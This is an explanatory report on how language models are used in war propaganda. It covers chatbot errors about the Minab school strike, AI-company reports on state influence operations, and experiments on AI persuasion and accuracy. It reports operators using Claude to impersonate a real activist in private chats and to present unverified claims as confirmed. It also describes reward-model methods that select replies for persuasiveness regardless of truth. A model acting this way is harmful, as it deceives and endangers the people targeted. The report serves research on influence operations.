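# Language models in war propaganda, and whether truth persuades better

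## What is war propaganda, and what does conversational AI add?

War propaganda is organised communication that a party to a war uses to try to shift a population's beliefs or conduct in its own favour. The audience may be its own citizens, the enemy's, or those of a neutral country, and the content may be true or false. Governments long relied on leaflets, radio and film. Some now also use language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and can write and converse. Since a short conversation with such a system can shift political opinions, it matters whether a truthful system would persuade better than one built to mislead.

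Chatbots can enter disputes about a war, as they did after a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). Footage spread on the social network X, where users asked the platform's built-in AI assistant, Grok, about it. According to *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, a review by the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, Grok's replies placed the videos in Peshawar, Pakistan, and linked them to a 2014 school attack. When users asked about a photograph of freshly dug graves, some replies placed it in Jakarta and others gave a different explanation. The videos and the photograph were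 both from Minab. Factnameh does not record whether the users were in Iran. Google's assistant Gemini also misidentified the graves, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*.

These people were asking about an event that governments were disputing. Associated Press reporters wrote in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (South China Morning Post, 2026) that a US missile had struck the school and that Washington had still not directly accepted blame. A week earlier, President Trump had said he had seen nothing to make him believe the US was responsible. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relayed a Bloomberg report that an unreleased Pentagon review had blamed the US strike on flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance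 on AI. Some Iranian opposition accounts abroad had called the photograph of the graves AI-generated.

A person who asked Grok in good faith could get a wrong answer that happened to help those who denied the event. Factnameh names no sponsor behind the error, and an error without a sponsor is not propaganda, but propagandists can still use it. Factnameh found that people took Grok's wrong answers as confirmation and passed them on.

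### Open, hidden and forged sources

Scholars sort propaganda by how it presents its source. White propaganda names its sponsor. Grey propaganda leaves the source unstated, like an unsigned leaflet or a news site with no visible owner. Black propaganda names a false source, often the enemy or a respected neutral body. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes Iranian state-aligned campaigns. One of them falsely credited claims about the 2026 war to American research institutes, a clear example of black propaganda.

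An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to sway an audience, often with its sponsor hidden. The term covers all the accounts, websites and posting schedules behind the campaign, while "propaganda" refers to the content it puts out.

Content under any of these labels can be true or false. The photograph of the Minab graves that Iran's foreign minister posted was authentic, and it also served the Iranian state's case against its enemies, which makes it white propaganda with true content. *LLMs as information warriors?* (Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues, 2024) uses an earlier definition of information warfare that likewise covers both information and disinformation. A true statement will often produce the effect a sponsor wants with less risk of exposure. Ukraine's project I Want to Live, which tells Russian soldiers how to surrender, depends on a promise of decent treatment. The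 Irregular Warfare Initiative's *I Want to Live* describes the project's videos of captured soldiers, one of whom recalls Ukrainians sharing their last bottle of water. His account may well be accurate, but he was speaking in captivity, and his captors chose which testimonies to publish.

Selection of that kind makes it necessary to distinguish "true" from "honest". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for changing minds with reasons that people can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Experimenters use the word more loosely, for any change of opinion that a conversation causes, whether through a good argument or an invented statistic. Deception means deliberately leading someone to believe what the speaker thinks is false. A speaker can do this by lying or by paltering, which means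 using true statements to create a false impression.

Suppose an official, asked whether a missile hit a school in Minab, replies only that a naval facility linked to the Revolutionary Guard stands at that spot. Factnameh confirms that there is such a facility next to the school. The official has said nothing false, but a listener may believe that no school was involved. Real video can mislead in the same way. In May 2025, footage of Palestinians cheering in a food queue at an aid site in Rafah went viral, and some viewers called it AI-generated. The forensic specialist Hany Farid found no sign that it was. According to Alimardani and Rigot, the footage was real but was used deceptively to suggest that Palestinians welcomed the militarised organisation running the site. Paltering, which means misleading people with accurate information, complicates any plan for a truth-constrained model,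 one that its operator instructs or trains to use only accurate statements. Such a model could follow that rule exactly and still mislead.

### What a model adds to a leaflet

A language model first learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text. This lets it write in many styles and languages, but gives it no particular purpose. Developers then shape its behaviour through post-training, usually to make its answers helpful and safe, though it can be used to make them persuasive instead. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained for persuasion by fitting a second model to some 56,000 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn the system generated at least twelve candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, regardless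 of accuracy.

An operator can also steer a trained model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and the user normally never sees. The simplest prompt in those experiments was "Be as persuasive as you can". Others called for storytelling, moral appeals, or facts and evidence. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) expects prompts and well-designed personas to matter more in practice than retraining. He also expects serious operators to run downloadable models on their own machines, because a company that hosts a model can notice misuse and block it.

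The same leaflet goes to everyone, and a reader who thinks "but your side bombed the market last week" gets no reply. Conversational AI, a language model in back-and-forth dialogue, can answer that objection in the reader's own language at any hour. Dialogue does seem to make the model more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further on a 100-point scale in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written. It is less clear that answering objections causes the difference. Olejnik quotes an election study by Lin and colleagues in which the model persuaded people less in conversations where it tried harder to pre-empt objections, though they note that it may have done so mostly with people who were already resisting.

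Conversational AI is also attractive because it costs less, but this advantage is easy to overstate. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, against about $100 by traditional campaign methods. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people. War can also cut off the connection that chatbots need and leaflets don't. Some of the Israeli evacuation notices to Tehran in June 2025 went out during an internet and communications blackout, when no chatbot could have answered a question about them.

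### Four ways to reach a population

An operator can run **hidden personas that reply to people**, using accounts that pose as ordinary citizens and a model that writes their side of the exchange. The use of AI to write such accounts' posts is well documented, but its use to hold conversations is less so. Euromaidan Press' *Digital occupation* reports more than 3,600 bots that posted over 316,000 AI-generated comments in Telegram channels for occupied parts of Ukraine. Schneier's *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025) relays an assessment that Israel's government or a closely supervised contractor ran a similar campaign. However, DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025), from the investigators who studied the Telegram network, observes that the accounts did not engage in actual discussion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues,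 2026) says that covert operations now "reportedly" use AI for two-way conversations, and that hedge seems about right.

Ukraine has had an openly labelled government chatbot since September 2022, when, as LB.ua's *Ukraine creates chatbot for Russians who want to surrender* (2022) reported, the I Want to Live project opened a Telegram bot for Russian soldiers. RBC-Ukraine relays a Ukrainian brigade's account of Russian infantrymen in Kupiansk who wrote to the bot, sent their coordinates and surrendered. But the bot takes applications, which requires no language model, and Ukrainian soldiers kept up the contact and supervised the surrender. A labelled language model that argues a government's case with anyone is well within current technology, but the surrender bot is not evidence that one is in use.

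Sending private messages to soldiers or civilians is an established propaganda practice. Espreso (2023) reported a statement by Ukraine's armed forces that Russia was sending Ukrainians calls to surrender over the messaging app Signal, in imitation of I Want to Live. AI has already been used to generate content, and Alimardani and Rigot describe AI-generated emergency alerts that circulated among Iranians alongside official ones. These examples don't show a model going on to talk with the frightened recipient, but that is not a remote possibility, since political campaigns in peacetime reportedly already use AI to text back and forth with voters.

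People also bring questions about war to the AI assistants they already use, so nobody has to win their attention first. Minab is one example, but it was not the first. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the June 2025 war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers. Such errors do not prove that a government can steer the answers in its favour.

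### How researchers measure persuasion

In the usual experiment, people first rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to talk to a model instructed to argue for the statement, and the rest to a control group. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating among people who talked to the model minus the control group's average, in percentage points.

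If both groups start at 40, and the persuasion group ends at 50 and the control group at 41, the effect is 9 points rather than 10, because something other than the arguments moved the control group by one point. Some studies have no control group and compare people only with their earlier answers, so they would count all 10 points as the model's effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had the control group chat with an AI about a non-political topic, so that the effect of talking to a chatbot would not be counted as persuasion.

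A 9-point effect could mean that everyone shifted a little or that a few people shifted a lot. It does not mean that 9% of people changed sides. Relative figures can also make an effect sound larger. Conversation beat the written message by 2.94 points, which is the same result as "41% more persuasive". Ratings on a screen also don't show how people will act. The 2026 study measured donations of real money as well and followed up with its participants months later, but no survey comes close to reproducing a decision to surrender or to leave a city.

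To assess truthfulness, researchers count the checkable factual claims in each conversation, which they call information density, and rate each claim for accuracy. In the 2026 study, an automated system extracted the claims and checked them by web search. This method is reasonable for British domestic policy, the subject of those conversations, but it would have worked poorly for Minab in the first hours, when the web was full of wrong answers.

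### Three tests of a truth advantage

A truth advantage exists when true claims persuade people more than false ones, or when truthful speakers persuade people more than deceptive ones. Whether there is one depends on the comparison, and at least three comparisons are worth making.

One question is whether a single persuader can convince a single listener of a true claim more easily than a false one. The cleanest test is to have the same model argue for each and compare how far listeners move toward each claim. Counting accurate and inaccurate claims after the conversations gives weaker evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the two were about equally associated with persuasion, but they had not assigned the falsehoods at random, so other differences between the conversations could be masking an effect.

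Audiences in a war usually hear from more than one side, so it also matters whether the honest side wins when both sides speak. Opponents can expose lies, which should help whoever has the facts, but they can also call a genuine photograph fake, as happened with the graves at Minab. An experiment with one persuader per listener can't show which effect is larger.

The remaining comparison is over months or years, and the question is whether a reputation for honesty helps the speaker. A lie that succeeds today may make people less likely to believe the liar later, when the liar urgently needs to be believed. Alimardani and Rigot report that in June 2025 some Iranians, after decades of official lies, assumed that their government was exaggerating or inventing the deaths from Israeli and US strikes, until they saw the consequences themselves. Their essay is not a survey, so it doesn't show how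 many people reasoned this way, but it suggests that lost trust can harm the public as well as the liar. Many of the same people also distrusted Israel's warnings of coming strikes, so they had no source they could rely on during the strikes.

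## How are language models being used in current wars?

In the wars of 2025 and 2026, propagandists have used language models mainly to write, translate and plan. Only a few documented operations have used a model to exchange messages with the people they were trying to influence.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that run the models. They can see what an operator types, so they often learn of a campaign before its first post appears, but they can't easily follow the post afterwards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its first report on influence operations in May 2024, naming operations based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel. According to Michigan Public (2024), these operations had used OpenAI's tools to write comments in several languages, invent biographies for fake accounts and debug code. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine more operations.

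Such reports are a poor guide to how common the practice is. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and a government that runs a downloadable model on its own machines may never appear in them.

### Iran

Iran's operations are among the best documented. Anthropic traced three of them to people working in or for state propaganda bodies: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to the culture ministry; the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory. Besides posts, the operators had Claude write doctrine manuals, personas, databases of people to target, and planning papers for ministers, including a nine-part portfolio for influence abroad and a plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic estimates that this work would otherwise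 have taken a fully staffed programme office.

The operators also used Claude to turn official intelligence bulletins into messages in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and planned to work in 20 languages. In Mashhad, dozens of activists reissued the security services' public reports under personas with no visible tie to those services. Some of those reports may have been accurate, in which case only the apparent source was false. The Bina operator went further, writing in the official voice of a Revolutionary Guard spokesperson, and was responsible for the false claims, mentioned earlier, credited to the American institutes CSIS, Brookings and RAND. Anthropic found some material from the three operations on Guard-aligned channels on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app, but gives no audience figures.

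The Iranian content that foreigners noticed most came from video and voice generators, so it is only indirectly relevant to language models. A group called Explosive Media made rap videos with Lego-style figures of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu. One video shows the two men launching the strike on the school in Minab. According to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, the group needs about 24 hours to make a two-minute video. Brandt writes in *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back* that the videos have been viewed millions of times.

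Brandt also reports that official Iranian accounts on X received roughly 900 million views in fifty days, with more than thirty times the engagement of the previous fifty days. That total seems to cover everything the accounts posted, and some of their best-known posts were a single typed line that didn't require AI. One such post, "We've lost the keys," was a reply to Trump's demand that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz.

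It is still unclear who is behind the Lego videos. Explosive Media first presented itself as independent, but a representative later told the BBC that the Iranian regime was a "customer". Tasnim, a news agency controlled by the Revolutionary Guard, reposted the videos almost as soon as they appeared. Some journalists thought a watermark on early releases linked the group to a Guard-affiliated film foundation, but the group denied the link. Recorded Future found no evidence that the state makes the videos itself, but thinks the state very likely hires or co-opts people who do.

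Other videos were plain fabrications. On 1 March Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and an AI-generated video of the ship in flames circulated at the same time. According to Recorded Future, the social media analysis firm Cyabra identified 47 fake accounts whose AI-generated scenes of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families drew over 40 million views. Hundreds of these videos probably came from two or three prompts.

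Hidden networks also changed subject quickly. One that researchers call Storm-2035 had been posting in favour of Scottish independence and against the British monarchy, but switched to praising the Iranian regime within 24 hours of the first strikes on 28 February. OpenAI had earlier caught the same network using ChatGPT to write for different personas in different languages.

The fakes made it easier to dismiss real images. In January, Iranian state media broadcast an AI-generated video of a huge pro-government crowd around a flag. Later, during the war, people claimed that real pictures of pro-government gatherings in Tehran were AI-generated, including some by *New York Times* photojournalists.

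People inside Iran saw much less of this. Recorded Future reports an 88-day internet blackout that began on 8 January 2026, during the crackdown on protests. If it was continuous, it lasted into early April, more than a month after the war began. During that time, the state was more likely to reach its own citizens through domestic apps such as Eitaa. Because of the blackout, outsiders also have little evidence of what Iranians saw, let alone what they believed.

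### Russia

Russian state-media staff used Claude for sub-editing. Anthropic describes a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova who used it to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. These ran on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets repeated them, so one claim looked like several independent reports. The same person spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the election of September 2025.

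A contractor wrote Latin American Spanish articles for Sputnik en Español, and text identical to Claude's output appeared on Sputnik Africa's X account. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to turn newswires and material from the Defence Ministry and the foreign intelligence service into on-screen headlines, captions and voice-over scripts. At least one of these aired. In one of the state-media cases, Claude had marked claims as unverified, and the operator told it to present them as confirmed.

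Anthropic gives only one view count for this material, about 2,000 for a single Telegram post. The broadcast copy presumably reached far more people, because RT already had an audience.

The reach of AI-written propaganda can depend heavily on having an existing audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has some 1.4 million subscribers. The user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. Six tweets are a small sample, but they all came from the same model and prompt, so the model is unlikely to explain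 the difference in views.

The same report describes a Russian operator who used ChatGPT to write long articles praising Russia and criticising Ukraine, Britain and the United States. African news sites published many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he exists.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an invented think tank, the International Burke Institute, with a "sovereignty index" that was flattering to Russia. ChatGPT wrote only the promotional posts. Of the 36 institute articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of existing work. The posts typically drew few views, though Telegram channels tied to the operators had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

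### Wars in Africa

A commercial operation used Claude to write articles for about 70 fake news sites, including articles about the fighting between Congo and Rwanda. Anthropic traced the sites to LKM Company, an advertising agency in France. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the stories. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote real journalism with a political slant, sometimes in opposite directions for different readers. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other.

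The network ran 318 articles on Congo, most of them favourable to its government. Anthropic calls this a heavy focus, but they make up less than 4% of the 8,913 or more articles the network published. The Congo page was for a time the network's most shared, which is a better sign of priority. Anthropic suspects that one or more paying customers had a stake in the conflict, but it could not identify them and found no evidence that any government directed the work. Most of the articles drew little visible response.

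In the Central African Republic, the link to a state is clearer. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary group Wagner founded and paid for, according to the research project All Eyes on Wagner. The station broadcast pro-Russian and anti-French talking points as if local journalists had written them. Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and it scored employees' articles to help decide whom to dismiss.

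Anthropic links another operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation targeted, among others, the Muslim Brotherhood and UN investigators who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation, and had Claude write testimony for two people to read at the UN Human Rights Council. Neither testimony mentioned the Emirates. Anthropic states in its overview of the cases that ghost-written testimony was read out in a live session, but does not confirm in its detailed account that the testimony reached its intended audience.

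### The United States, Israel, Ukraine and China

The American evidence is about intended use. Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, reported on a US Special Operations Command wish list of technology it hopes to buy within five to seven years. For its campaigns aimed at foreign audiences, the command wanted several language models working together as agents, each with a specialised role, "to increase the scale of influence operations". It said that the internet moves too fast for military personnel to keep up, and that a purpose-built system could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". It also aimed to "suppress dissenting arguments".

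A spokesperson, Dan Lessard, acknowledged the command's interest in such tools. He told Biddle that humans would oversee them and that the command's online campaigns do not target Americans. The document shows what the command wanted, but not whether it later bought or used such a system.

The evidence on Israel includes a 2024 operation that OpenAI traced to the country and the assessment, mentioned earlier, that the Israeli government or a contractor ran an AI-assisted campaign against Iran. Anthropic also reported a project by S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, whose platform was probably meant for customers in the Gulf. Claude wrote posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas on both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage, and a private company's pilot is weak evidence about the Israeli state. Anthropic traced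 none of its nine influence cases to the Ukrainian government.

China's known operations are large, but their visible results are poor. OpenAI banned a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations". The operations involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local machines. One campaign attacked Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts from China that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. All of this was peacetime work, but Recorded Future notes that at the start of the Iran war, a China-linked network also began posting AI-generated content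 against the American strikes.

### Operations that talked to people

The clearest example of a model talking with its targets comes from an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, and its political front. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and learn his style. They then had it impersonate him in live political conversations with his contacts, including people inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know that AI was involved.

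The operators then went through about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also sent an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Talking candidly about politics with someone posing as a friend is dangerous for people living under the Iranian government, even if it doesn't change their opinions.

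Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran over 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when each one should comment on, like, share or ignore a real user's post. The personas promoted moderate political views and aimed for long-term engagement, and none of their posts went viral. They "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts, but that figure includes likes as well as replies, so it doesn't show how many people talked back. The operation resembled state campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm that a state was behind it and does not link it to a particular war.

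The Burke Institute's operators also had ChatGPT write replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack. The replies typically asked the user to follow the institute's channel, which is closer to advertising than to argument.

Spies have gone further than propagandists in using language models to hold conversations. An operator who was probably working for China, and who knew no Arabic, used Claude for several days to contact people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in, and the operator offered money for information. According to Recorded Future, Google's February 2026 threat report describes Iranian hackers who gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to get a response. Google calls the method "rapport-building phishing" because the attackers hold a believable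 conversation before they send the malicious file. It makes sense that spies did this first, since a single well-placed contact can justify days of attention, while a propagandist needs to reach thousands of people.

### How far the content travelled

OpenAI and Anthropic both grade operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a message has spread from where the operators planted it. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, designed it for investigators who discover a campaign halfway through and cannot poll its audience. The right-hand column of this table gives the companies' own ratings.

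| Category | How far the content has spread | Operations rated there |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Kenyan campaign of bulk-written tweets (domestic politics) |
| Two | Several platforms with no spread beyond the first audience, or several communities on one platform | The Congo-Rwanda news sites; the MEK-linked network |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The three Iranian institutions; the Emirati operation; Rybar (top end); the Burke Institute (low end) |
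| Four | Mainstream media | Radio Lengo Songo; the Godsin articles (low end) |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | None of these |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of these |

The Lego videos reached at least Category Four by these definitions, since the BBC and the *New Yorker* both interviewed people behind them. The video of the burning aircraft carrier drew a public rebuke from Trump, but Nimmo had in mind public figures who pass a message on, and a rebuke hardly does that.

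An operation can be rated above another that has a larger audience. The fictional Dr Godsin is in a higher category than Rybar because small news sites published his articles, while no mainstream outlet was seen to pick up Rybar's. But Rybar has a far larger following. The biggest known Facebook page in the Godsin operation had about 3,000 followers. The ratings also fit state media poorly, because a script written for RT starts out inside a broadcaster and has nothing to break out of. Anthropic gives its Russian state-media cases no category.

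The scale fits conversations worst. The MEK-linked network is rated Two, the same as a set of news sites that hardly anyone read, although it was talking privately with people inside Iran. Anthropic had called for additional measures after its 2025 case. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that also covers individual exchanges with an AI, how well personas have settled into a community, and the information that models contain, which matters if chatbots repeat planted stories.

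### Views and changed minds

Even a perfect count of the people who saw a message would not show whether it changed anyone's mind. Nimmo gives the example of two opposing rallies that a Russian troll farm secretly organised in Houston in May 2016. Nimmo at first considered the operation a success, but fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. Without knowing what the organisers wanted, Nimmo could not say whether they had succeeded. View counts are also an imperfect measure of reach, because fake accounts can inflate them and the same person may be counted many times.

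SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a stricter test, defining influence as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign. None of the companies' case studies includes such a comparison. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

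Anthropic found that most of the content in its 2026 cases drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest real reach came through state radio and television. Iran's most-viewed posts also came from openly government-run accounts. The 47 fake accounts that Cyabra reported are an exception, if their 40 million views were real. Hidden campaigns have generally had trouble finding an audience, and using a model to write faster does little to solve that.

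CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* comes closest to showing which messages worked. CSIS, one of the three think tanks whose names the Bina operator had misused, collected 9,012 posts from the feeds of 19 suspicious Bluesky accounts during the first month of the Iran war. Posts that played on divisions within Western countries reached an estimated 293,666 users and got about 41% more reposts than the baseline, while posts about Iranian strength and victimhood got about 35% fewer.

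The comparison can't show whether real grievances spread better than invented victories, because both groups mixed true material with false. CSIS also stresses that it has not proved any link between the 19 accounts and Iran. Only about 58% of the posts were the accounts' own. The rest were reposts of other people, some of whom may have been Americans who opposed the war. CSIS cites polling in which 61% of Americans disapproved of the war, but repost counts can't show how many of them would have supported it if they hadn't seen the posts.

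## How far can language models move political opinions, and by what means?

In the largest experiments to date, talking with a language model for about ten minutes moved people's political opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Most of that shift fades within months. Unlike the companies' reports on influence operations, the evidence here comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers pay people to read or talk.

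For an early experiment, reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues started with six propaganda articles that investigators had linked to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write about each topic, giving it a sentence or two with the original article's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 Americans. Each person read articles on two of the topics and rated a one-sentence thesis for each, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US-Mexico border wall. Their ratings on the other four topics, which they had not read about, served as the control.

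Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the thesis. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version. Leaving out the two of GPT-3's 18 articles that never made the intended point raised its figure to 45.6%. Better-written instructions and examples raised it to 46.4%. With those instructions and the best of three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda.

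That last figure is probably too high, because the researchers identified the best articles from the readers' own responses. A propagandist would have to guess which articles were best, or pay for a survey first. The increases of 19 to 23 points also can't be compared directly with later results, because they measure the change in the share of people who agreed, while later studies average how far everyone moved along a scale. Several of the theses were obscure claims of fact, on which a reader may have had no opinion to defend.

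### Conversation against written text

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested conversations instead of articles. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments in the UK with 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, bringing the total to 76,977 participations. Nineteen models argued for stances on 707 issues, from housing to national security. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their full fee, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Across all conditions, a conversation moved opinion an average of 9.4 points toward the model's side, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed.

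Fixed messages moved opinion less than conversations did. GPT-4o's 200-word message moved opinion 6.1 points, about three points less than a conversation. GPT-4.5's message moved it 6.9 points, compared with about 10.5 for a conversation. So a message that an operator can post to everyone at once had about two thirds of the effect of a personal conversation. Part of the difference may come from quantity, since people who talked for nine minutes met more arguments than people who read 200 words.

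A smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A small study can easily miss a difference of three points, so the two results may be compatible.

### Size, training, personal data and instructions

Larger models persuade better, but the gain is modest. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computation used in a model's first phase of training. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion. Among commercial models from the big developers, size hardly predicted persuasion (0.32 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.18 to 1.85).

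Post-training explains much of the difference in persuasiveness between models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or Grok-3 (9.05), which are both thought to be larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them 8.62 points. The two versions are probably the same size, but OpenAI post-trained them differently. The researchers would expect a hundredfold increase in computation to produce a similar gap of about three points.

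The researchers also tried post-training models specifically to persuade. In one method, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. Their other method worked better. It used a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, the second model mentioned earlier, which scores candidate replies.

Suppose a participant who opposes a sugar tax writes that it would hurt poor families. The persuading model drafts twelve replies (twenty in the third experiment). One might cite a health statistic, another might tell a story, and a third might concede the point and move on to hospital costs. The reward model predicts how persuasive the conversation would be with each draft added, and the system sends the draft with the highest prediction. The process repeats each time the participant answers.

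The method doesn't change the persuading model, so an operator can use it with a commercial model that only its developer can retrain.

On open models, which anyone can download, the reward model added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. In the most striking case, from an earlier version of the paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their drafts are so similar that the reward model has little to choose from. The widely quoted figure that post-training raised persuasiveness by "as much as 51%" is therefore a best case.

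To copy the method, a propagandist would need thousands of conversations with opinion ratings from before and after each one. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, doesn't release such transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in later experiments also nine details such as age, ideology and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. The operators linked to the People's Mojahedin, who built psychological profiles of their contacts in Iran, may therefore have gained less persuasive power from the profiles than they hoped. But they had thousands of private messages to work from, far more than a survey form provides, and a profile has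 other uses, such as choosing whom to approach.

The choice of instructions mattered more. Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The most effective prompt, which told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions 10.60 points. The plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them 8.34 points, and the next best prompt beat it by 1.37 points. Two approaches that work for human campaigners did worse than the plain instruction. These were moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views at length. Either might still work better when a person uses it.

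The researchers also estimated how far an operator could move opinion by combining the best model, prompt, training and personal data. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations. In those conversations, opinion moved by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed.

### Why more facts go with more persuasion

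The persuasive prompts and models all produced more checkable claims. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, against fewer than 10 with other prompts. The reward model, which had no instruction to favour facts, also raised the number of claims in the open models' conversations. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the differences in persuasion between their experimental conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

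This result surprised some political scientists, who had expected people to reject facts that conflict with their party or identity. The researchers assigned prompts at random, so they know that the information prompt caused more persuasion. But they didn't assign the number of claims, so the result doesn't prove that making more claims persuades people. A model told to give evidence will probably also write longer, more specific and more confident replies, and any of these differences could explain some of the effect. The correlation is also uncertain because there were only eight prompts. The estimate is 0.77, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.99.

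Other evidence makes it more likely that facts matter in some way. In the voter experiments described below, models became far less persuasive when researchers stopped them from using facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed new conversations in 2026, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone doesn't explain why the models persuade.

They still could not tell why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds convincing, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If most of the persuasion comes from one apt fact, a model with a few good facts loses little by sticking to them. But if people respond to the number of claims, a model that runs out of true ones is at a disadvantage against a model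 that invents more.

### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

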